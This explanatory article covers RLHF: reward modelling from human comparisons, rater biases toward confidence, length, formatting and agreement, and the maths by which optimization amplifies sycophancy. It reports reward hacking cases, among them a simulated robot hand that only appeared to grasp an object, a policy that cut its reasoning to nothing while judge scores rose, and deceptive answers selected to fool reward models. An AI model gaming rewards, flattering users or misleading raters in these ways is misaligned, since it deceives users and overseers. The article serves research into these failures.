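# Human judgement as a reward for language-model reasoning, and how it misleads

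## How does a human judgement become a reward?

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but doesn't make it good at answering questions, so developers then train it by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score derives from people's opinions of the answers. The method assumes that people tend to prefer the better answer. That is true almost by definition for a joke or a letter of condolence, but it can fail for reasoning, because a wrong argument can look right.

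Suppose a driver goes to the next town at 30 mph and returns by the same road at 60 mph. What is the average speed for the round trip? The whole of one answer is "40 mph, because if the town is 30 miles away, the trip out takes an hour and the trip back takes half an hour, which makes 60 miles in an hour and a half." The other answer has headings and numbered steps, which argue that both legs cover the same distance and so deserve equal weight, that the mean of 30 and 60 is 45, and, as a sanity check, that 45 lies between the two speeds, as an average should.

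The answer 45 is wrong because the driver spends twice as long at the slow speed as at the fast one, so the slow speed counts for more in the average. A rater (anyone who scores or compares a model's answers) who does the calculation will find the error in under a minute. But a rater with two hundred more pairs to judge may well skip the calculation and pick 45, because that answer comes with a principle, a derivation and a check.

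### Collecting comparisons

The method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a backflip. Having a person score every attempt would have been impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second neural network learned to predict the choices and then supplied the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because in some domains people found comparisons easier to give, and they were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

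In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, or paid raters. They wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, and then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves labour because a single ordering of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

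Some details of this set-up matter for reasoning. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the annotators had to guess what the user wanted. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, and the team asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only for the final evaluation. Two annotators looking at the same pair of responses agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call that quite high, and it probably is for open-ended requests, but a second annotator would still have disagreed with the first in more than a quarter of cases.

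### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how well raters would like the answer. Raters never supply that number. They supply choices, and a formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P over the recorded choices, so that it gives a higher probability to the choices raters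 made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that example answers written by their annotators score zero on average.

Suppose that 73 of every 100 hurried raters choose 45 mph, the wrong answer. The best-fitting gap is then 1 in favour of that answer, because the formula has no term for correctness. A thousand more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This accounts for slips, which favour each answer equally often, but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

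Reward models predict raters' choices fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on the choices of some annotators and tested them on those of others. The models predicted the new annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training set. Annotators agreed with one another at a similar rate, so there was little room to do better.

### Training the policy

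In the last stage, the language model is trained using the reward model. Researchers call the language model the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. It answers a question, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the probabilities to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. A developer can always stop, collect comparisons on the newest answers and fit a new reward model.

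Developers don't usually maximise the score alone. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. For each answer the policy gives, the answer's current probability is divided by its probability under the starting model. KL is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the policy's answers. A policy that hasn't changed has a KL of zero, and an answer that has become ten times as probable has a log ratio of about 2.3. The developer chooses β, which sets how much the reward must rise to justify each unit of drift. The penalty is used because the reward model learned mostly from comparisons of the kind of answers the starting model gives, and its scores for other kinds are unreliable.

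A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws N answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. The distribution of the selected answers still differs from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested both methods to see how strongly one can optimize against a reward model. Human comparisons cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models were trained on its choices. As the policy's score from the smaller model increased, its score from the large model rose at first and later fell. A KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It didn't raise the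 large model's score for a given amount of drift from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a follow-up from September 2026, gives a rough formula for the limit, in which performance grows with the square root of the KL or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, further drift gains nothing unless the developer collects many more comparisons, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of their number.

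RLHF can still reduce mistakes, because people's preferences carry information about truth. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. But these tasks are the easy case for a human judge, because the annotator can check the answer against the text.

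### Three rewards and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) usefully distinguishes three meanings of "reward". The true reward is what the developer wants, which here is a correct answer with a correct argument. The human reward is the judgement a real rater gives with limited time and knowledge. The training reward is the automatic score used to train the policy, usually a reward model's output. For the driver's question, the true reward favours 40 and the hurried rater's human reward favours 45. The training reward favours whatever the reward model has learned to score highly from many such choices, which might just be numbered steps.

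The human reward differs from the true reward because raters make mistakes, and the training reward differs from the human reward because the reward model makes mistakes about the raters. The training reward therefore inherits both kinds of mistake. Wen and colleagues have figures that show their relative size on one task, judging whether a computer program is correct. In a pilot study their raters mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so they used passing the two simplest available tests as the training reward. This crude stand-in predicted the raters' verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

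Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true reward to fall. The broader definition is more useful here because a policy that becomes more convincing without becoming more correct is already a problem.

The best-known early case comes from the 2017 project on robots and games, in which raters judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes the episode, concedes that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white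 lines into the scene to help raters judge depth. The error was the raters', since the reward model had correctly learned that they approved of these clips.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) shows the opposite failure. It trained a policy for Indian languages against an LLM judge, a language model that does the rater's job. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the policy copied the Indian-language source. When the training also rewarded short reasoning, the average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, and the judge's scores still improved because it did not grade the reasoning. The paper checked this judge only against labels from other models, never against the preferences of Indian-language speakers.

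Wen and colleagues argue that hacks that exploit only the training reward are less harmful because people recognise the bad output and reject it, as anyone who asked for English and received Hindi would. The robot hand is more worrying because it fooled the people whose job was to catch the failure. Hacks that fool people should be harder to find, since the policy trains on the reward model's scores and never directly on the raters' verdicts, so it has to find a trick that works on the model and happens to work on people too. But a reward model trained to imitate people will tend to share their weaknesses.

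### Verifiable rewards

The driver's question can be scored without a rater, because the answer is already known to be 40. A verifiable reward is computed by a check, such as a comparison with a known answer, a set of tests for a program, or a proof checker, with no human judgement of quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that the training objective stays the same as in RLHF and the check replaces the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for mathematics. The policy must write its final answer in a marked place, and a program gives some reward for following the format and some for matching the known answer. Under this scheme, an answer of 45 mph earns nothing for correctness, however well it is presented.

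The same paper points to the difficulty of comparing answers. A simple comparison may accept "40 mph" but reject "forty miles per hour" and "120/3", though all three express the same answer. A written proof has no final answer to compare.

A check on the final answer also doesn't cover how the policy got to 40. It gives full marks to a lucky guess with an invented derivation, and Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that this encourages fabricated reasoning. How often such guesses occur is less clear. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and found very few with any of the models they tried. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which means bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. That seems plausible for problems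 of this type, though a language model graded the reasoning. The argument also gets weaker as the number of possible answers shrinks, since bad reasoning is right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

### Where people's judgement still enters

Laboratories that publish their training methods now roughly separate tasks whose answers can be checked from those whose answers can't, and they largely no longer use human raters for problems with a known answer. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model of that name, describes simple right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains over the previous version to larger, more varied and more verifiable training tasks, with an unchanged training algorithm.

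However, the checker is often itself a language model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses fixed rules for logic and code, but in science and mathematics it uses a model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. In its tests, using a model beat using a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average. The model's task is much easier than a rater's because it is given the correct answer.

Tasks without a reference answer include advice, explanation, writing, long reports and arguments on open questions. The method for rewarding them still resembles the one from 2017. The Step developers train an LLM judge on pairs of answers with a recorded preference. They have it compare each new answer with a fixed baseline answer, and convert its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which becomes the reward. They subtract a penalty for length and give zero to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident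 claims, which suggests that the preferences alone did not penalise these enough. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding, and for helpfulness and safety, with human preferences among the training signals. Microsoft AI also uses such preferences to test whether better benchmark results make a model better to use, according to its *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*.

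*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces the human role further. It abandons reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses rubrics and has the policy itself act as the judge, training it at both jobs together with only a small set of human annotations. The paper reports that this makes the scoring very robust. But a policy and a judge that share one network presumably share blind spots too, a danger that Wang, Tian and colleagues see wherever the two develop side by side.

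A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. An LLM judge assesses each criterion separately, and a program combines the results into one reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends drawing the criteria from experts or a good substitute, and weighting factual correctness above style. The human judgement is then a decision about what should count, made before the answer exists, which is a real advantage over a hurried choice between two finished texts. For the driver's question, a rubric that begins with the criterion "weights each speed by the time spent at it" would count against the answer 45, but only if its author knew to include that criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training of several leading Chinese models but notes that the developers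 often document them only in part, so it is hard to tell how much of this judgement is still human.

The judges themselves are also checked against human opinion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three stronger models as a reference to detect when a policy is exploiting the judge it trained on. The researchers trusted the panel because its members agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as those graders agreed with one another. They describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

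An LLM judge can match people's verdicts for bad reasons. Developers commonly train a judge by giving it two answers and rewarding it for naming the one that people preferred. This is formally a verifiable reward, with the human preference as the answer key, but there are only two possible answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' written reasons with those of human critics and found that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed reasons, rising to 44% for one small judge model. In one of their examples, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge and the human critic chose the same answer. The critic rejected the other answer because it contained historical errors, while the judge said both were factually correct and chose the one with the better structure. To correct for this, the Step developers use another model to cut the judge's reward when the judge reaches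 the right preference by bad logic, and they report gains of 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark they ran.

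## What do raters reward in an argument besides its being right?

The hurried rater in the driver's example chose the wrong answer because it looked better argued. To find out whether real raters do this, researchers can look for patterns in thousands of recorded choices, or change one property of an answer and see whether people judge it differently. The second method gives better evidence about causes, because in recorded choices a longer or more confident answer may also have been a better one. Studies of both kinds find that raters reward accuracy, but also agreement with the user, a confident tone, length and tidy formatting. Raters give accuracy less weight when it is hard to check.

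### Patterns in recorded choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They asked GPT-4 which answer in each pair was more truthful, which was more authoritative, which agreed better with the user's beliefs, and so on through 23 features. They then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

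P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃]))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted list of features in place of the difference between two reward scores. With only a short list of features, it predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

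Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. An advantage on any one feature, when the others were equal, changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points.

One weakness is that the truthfulness labels came from GPT-4. The researchers checked the labels by hand and got similar results with another model. But if a false answer convinced the rater and GPT-4 also labelled it truthful, the analysis would count the rater's choice as a preference for truth.

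### Convincing answers to false beliefs

In a more direct test, the same team studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. They tested five assistants from 2023, and all of them showed it. One assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

To see whether raters encourage this, the team collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user who states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph correcting the user and 4,096 intended to deceive, and the team kept the deceptive paragraph that a reward model scored highest. For the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, the deceptive paragraph claimed that NASA's cameras have filters that turn it white. The team sorted the misconceptions by how likely another model, Claude 2, rated them to be true. The hardest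 group included "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational", which is false because √2 × √2 = 2.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the deceptive answer to a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. Some of that preference may be reasonable, because a bare denial explains nothing. When the truthful answer explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the deceptive answer 45% of the time.

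Five crowdworkers, people recruited online for short paid tasks, then judged each pair of explanations without access to the internet. They too tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so their mistakes came from being persuaded by the deceptive argument, not from flattery. However, the test favours deception, because it matched the best of thousands of deceptive paragraphs against an ordinary truthful one. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that a few of its misconceptions may be true.

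Optimizing answers against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

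In another test, the team instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, when none of the answers was truthful. The reward model favoured truthful answers on the whole, but much more weakly than a judge who knew the facts.

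### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting what the request said lowered it much less. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, so annotators agreed about them more (0.94 compared with 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

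The team then varied the tone by telling models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", telling them to answer cautiously and with uncertainty, or giving no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts to estimate the true error rates. The results for factual errors, excluding refusals, were as follows.

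| Tone requested | Texts crowdworkers marked as wrong | Texts the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive texts, the reverse of the true order. The sample of 300 also covered two other styles, so the differences within the last column are based on small samples, but the gap between the two columns is much larger. The cautious texts probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

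Difficult vocabulary had no such effect, though it can be a sign of expertise. In texts with long words and technical terms, crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors as in the others, while the researchers found slightly fewer.

Asking people about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although an irrelevant statement can be true. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence the specific judgements. Checking for specific errors also influenced the overall score somewhat, making it depend more on those errors.

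### Length and formatting

Length is harder to classify as a bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias from reward models, but acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers, that detail takes space, and that some users ask for it. Hosking and colleagues found that approval increased with length only until texts became repetitive. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that annotators had a slight preference for the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, and for the shorter one when it was large.

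Formatting has a clearer effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was slightly negative, at −0.12. People mostly still liked lists, but they liked jargon and vagueness much less than reward models did. This suggests that technical terms do well in recorded choices partly because they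 tend to come with better content, and that people are less impressed when someone adds only the terms.

A preference for lists can also be sensible, because numbered steps make an argument easier to follow and check. In the driver's example, however, the rater mistakenly treats the steps as a reason not to check.

### Time and expertise

Most of these judgements are quick. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check each pair of texts for errors, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a crowdworker had to read both texts, consider a list of error types and, according to the instructions, look up doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google.

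Experts also work fast when allowed to. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to compare answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison, but the median was 1.9 minutes. They picked the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

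The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones and brought lawyers back for another 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. They caution that this is not necessarily bias, since good legal work often involves covering edge cases, which makes an answer longer. Lengthening the weaker answers may also have improved them. The study doesn't measure how well lawyers catch mistakes, because "better" means only that the model was instructed to do better work.

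Slower and more explicit grading didn't help. When the lawyers scored answers against rubrics written by legal experts, they took a median of 4.7 minutes per answer and favoured the better one only 54.2% of the time. Combining many lawyers' comparisons did help, producing an order of the three quality levels that had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended one. But combining comparisons can't remove a preference for longer answers that the lawyers share.

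### Do reward models inherit these tastes?

Reward models' preferences resemble those of raters, but some are stronger and others are reversed. In the experiment with rewritten answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with four reward models and three LLM judges. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time on average. The reward models agreed with people fairly well on lists, but on jargon and vagueness they differed from the human majority more than half the time. The LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people were close to evenly divided.

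Some LLM judges also favour length more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 of the test pairs. In 248 of these, it chose the longer answer while people preferred the concise one. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries, and the longer one won about 74% of the decided pairs. The average difference was only 13 or 14 words, so the judges may have favoured either length itself or the one extra fact that those words could add.

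Developers have known for years that reward models can favour long answers, and newer models often have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model and four newer ones on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct answer of about 180 words each, plus a version of the correct answer padded to 477 words. The older model couldn't tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

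A preference for confidence still shows up in reward models. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models preferred the one stated directly, although a false claim does less harm with a warning attached. When only the correct answer carried the warning, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. In the driver's example, the choice would be between the correct "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 40 mph" and the wrong "The answer is 45 mph". The pattern resembles the crowdworkers' reaction to cautious texts, though neither study shows that the reward models learned it from human raters.

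Reward models also still favour agreement with the user. One test took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

### Flaws hidden in matching answers

When two answers have the same length and style, a reward model has to rely more on content. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with one sound and one flawed answer. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the sound answers. A language model then rewrote each sound answer to include one flaw, keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers were on average 1% longer. The other 419 pairs came from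 an existing collection of general questions.

The team tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs. Overall, the models preferred the sound answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, but the rate varied widely with the type of flaw.

| Flaw in the worse answer | How often the eight models preferred the sound answer |
|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 55% to 90% |
| Broken reasoning | 66% to 89% |
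| Excessive agreement or missing caveats | 63% to 86% |
| Answering a related but different question | 47% to 92% |
| Polished writing that hides a flaw | 72% to 88% |

The models did much worse than these averages on some kinds of flaw. When the flawed answer had necessary caveats removed, one model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time and another 40%. This is a serious mistake in law, because "you can sue if you file within two years" and "you can sue" are different advice. The broken-reasoning category has two subtypes, answers that leave out a required element and answers that reverse a key burden, such as who has to prove what. The models chose correctly 87 to 100% of the time on one subtype but only 46 to 79% on the other. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, came third overall, behind one with 8 billion and one with 3 billion. The benchmark is deliberately difficult,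 and a hurried rater without legal training might do no better than the models.

### Correcting the reward model

Some of these tastes are easy to remove. A reward model of this kind converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, the vector h, and calculates the reward as a weighted sum, r = w · h. Liu and colleagues take pairs on which the model wrongly preferred the flawed answer and average the difference between the flawed answer's h and the sound one's. This gives a direction associated with being fooled by that flaw. They then reduce the part of w that lies along such directions:

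w_new = w − αPw

P picks out that part of w, and α sets how much of it to subtract. The edit targeted several types of flaw in each model and raised the rate of correct choices on those types by an average of 21.1 percentage points, without retraining.

Fein and colleagues instead removed directions from h, which reduced the biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. The practical gain was small in at least one test, where the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

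Correcting for one bias can also lead a model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers attribute the result to the language model shifting towards other features that the reward model scored highly, once it could no longer gain reward from length. The penalty may also have raised confidence more directly, by discouraging caveats, which add length. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases, and none reported the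 measurements needed to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere.

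## When does training amplify the raters' mistakes?

Raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. In the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, no single feature changed the probability of a rater preferring an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Training can turn a weak preference in raters into a strong tendency in the policy, but it can also leave the policy unchanged or improve it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions for each outcome. The paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but its main result applies to any behaviour, including giving a wrong answer to the driver's question.

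### How optimization reweights answers

Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a given question, the policy that does this best has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The optimization pressure, β, is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that the earlier formula called β, so a larger β now means a weaker penalty and a policy that moves further toward higher reward.

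Each answer therefore gains or loses probability according to its weight, exp(βr). A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it carry more weight than average. To write this down, let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

change in the behaviour's share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. The proof is short. The behaviour's new share is the average of g × exp(βr) divided by Z, and subtracting the old share, the average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z.

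Now suppose that a user asks the driver's question and adds "I make it 45 mph." Some answers agree and the rest correct the mistake. If p is the share that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the agreeing and correcting answers, the formula becomes

change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

This is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a mistaken claim, and each scores 1 higher than any answer that corrects it. A reward model learns this gap when 73% of raters prefer the wrong answer. The share of agreeing answers rises to 54% at β = 1, 76% at β = 2, and 96% at β = 4. A heavily optimized policy therefore almost never gives the correct answer, even though 27% of raters preferred it.

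Because of the factor p(1 − p), the amount of drift depends on where the model starts. If only 2% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the share reaches 13% at β = 2, so a model that is sure of its facts drifts less. This protection is limited, because the odds still grow by the same factor as before, and at β = 4 the share reaches 53%. The protection is also weakest on hard questions, where the model is less sure of the answer and raters are easier to fool.

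When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of corrections)

Under light optimization, then, only the two averages matter. Under heavier optimization, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and the direction can reverse. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% are so persuasive that they score 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3, so light training reduces their share from 30% to 26% at β = 0.5. But their share rises to 31% at β = 1 and 71% at β = 2, and nearly all of that 71% consists of the persuasive answers. A developer who looked only at the lightly trained policy would conclude that the reward discouraged agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite reversal, in which a few outstanding corrections eventually dominate.

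Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, follows a similar rule:

change in the behaviour's share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one, so it depends on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even slightly, best-of-four returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections. When 70% of the starting model's answers are corrections, that happens 24% of the time, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

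The best-of-N formula describes the procedure exactly, but the formula for reinforcement learning describes an ideal end point, where training has found the best possible policy and the network can represent it. Real training runs stop short of that point and may take a different route. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies how training proceeds, with a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

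### When raters' choices create the gap

With a learned reward, the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the raters' choices, not from optimization. Specifically, it comes from their choices in what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, which are comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

Their measure of the raters' bias uses the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. The log-odds are 0 when P is 50%, about 1 when it is 73%, and 4.6 when it is 99%. The mixed-pair bias is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, weighted by how often the starting model gives each answer. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the log-odds for each pair equal the agreeing answer's reward minus the other answer's.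 The mixed-pair bias then equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the others, so if it is positive, light optimization makes agreement more common.

Even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, an agreeing answer can have a lower reward than the average correction. For example, there might be one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all the comparisons. But its average log-odds of winning are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.1, because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so its reward is lower than the average reward of the corrections.

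The same arithmetic applies with the roles exchanged, so training can make reasoning worse even when raters are usually right. Raters might prefer a correct argument to each of nine wrong ones 60% of the time, but almost always prefer a tenth wrong argument to the correct one. They would then be right in about 54% of comparisons, yet the wrong arguments would have a higher average reward than the correct one. So a developer can't tell from the raters' overall accuracy alone whether training will help, because that also depends on how badly the most convincing wrong arguments fool them.

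Real choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where, as a result, the mixed-pair bias is positive, at 0.32, but the best-fitting reward is slightly higher for corrections. They also prove a limit on this effect. If the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then agreement is sure to have the higher average reward when the bias exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22, the log-odds of a preference of about 56%, so even a weak preference for agreement can be enough if it is consistent. Both theorems still assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores.

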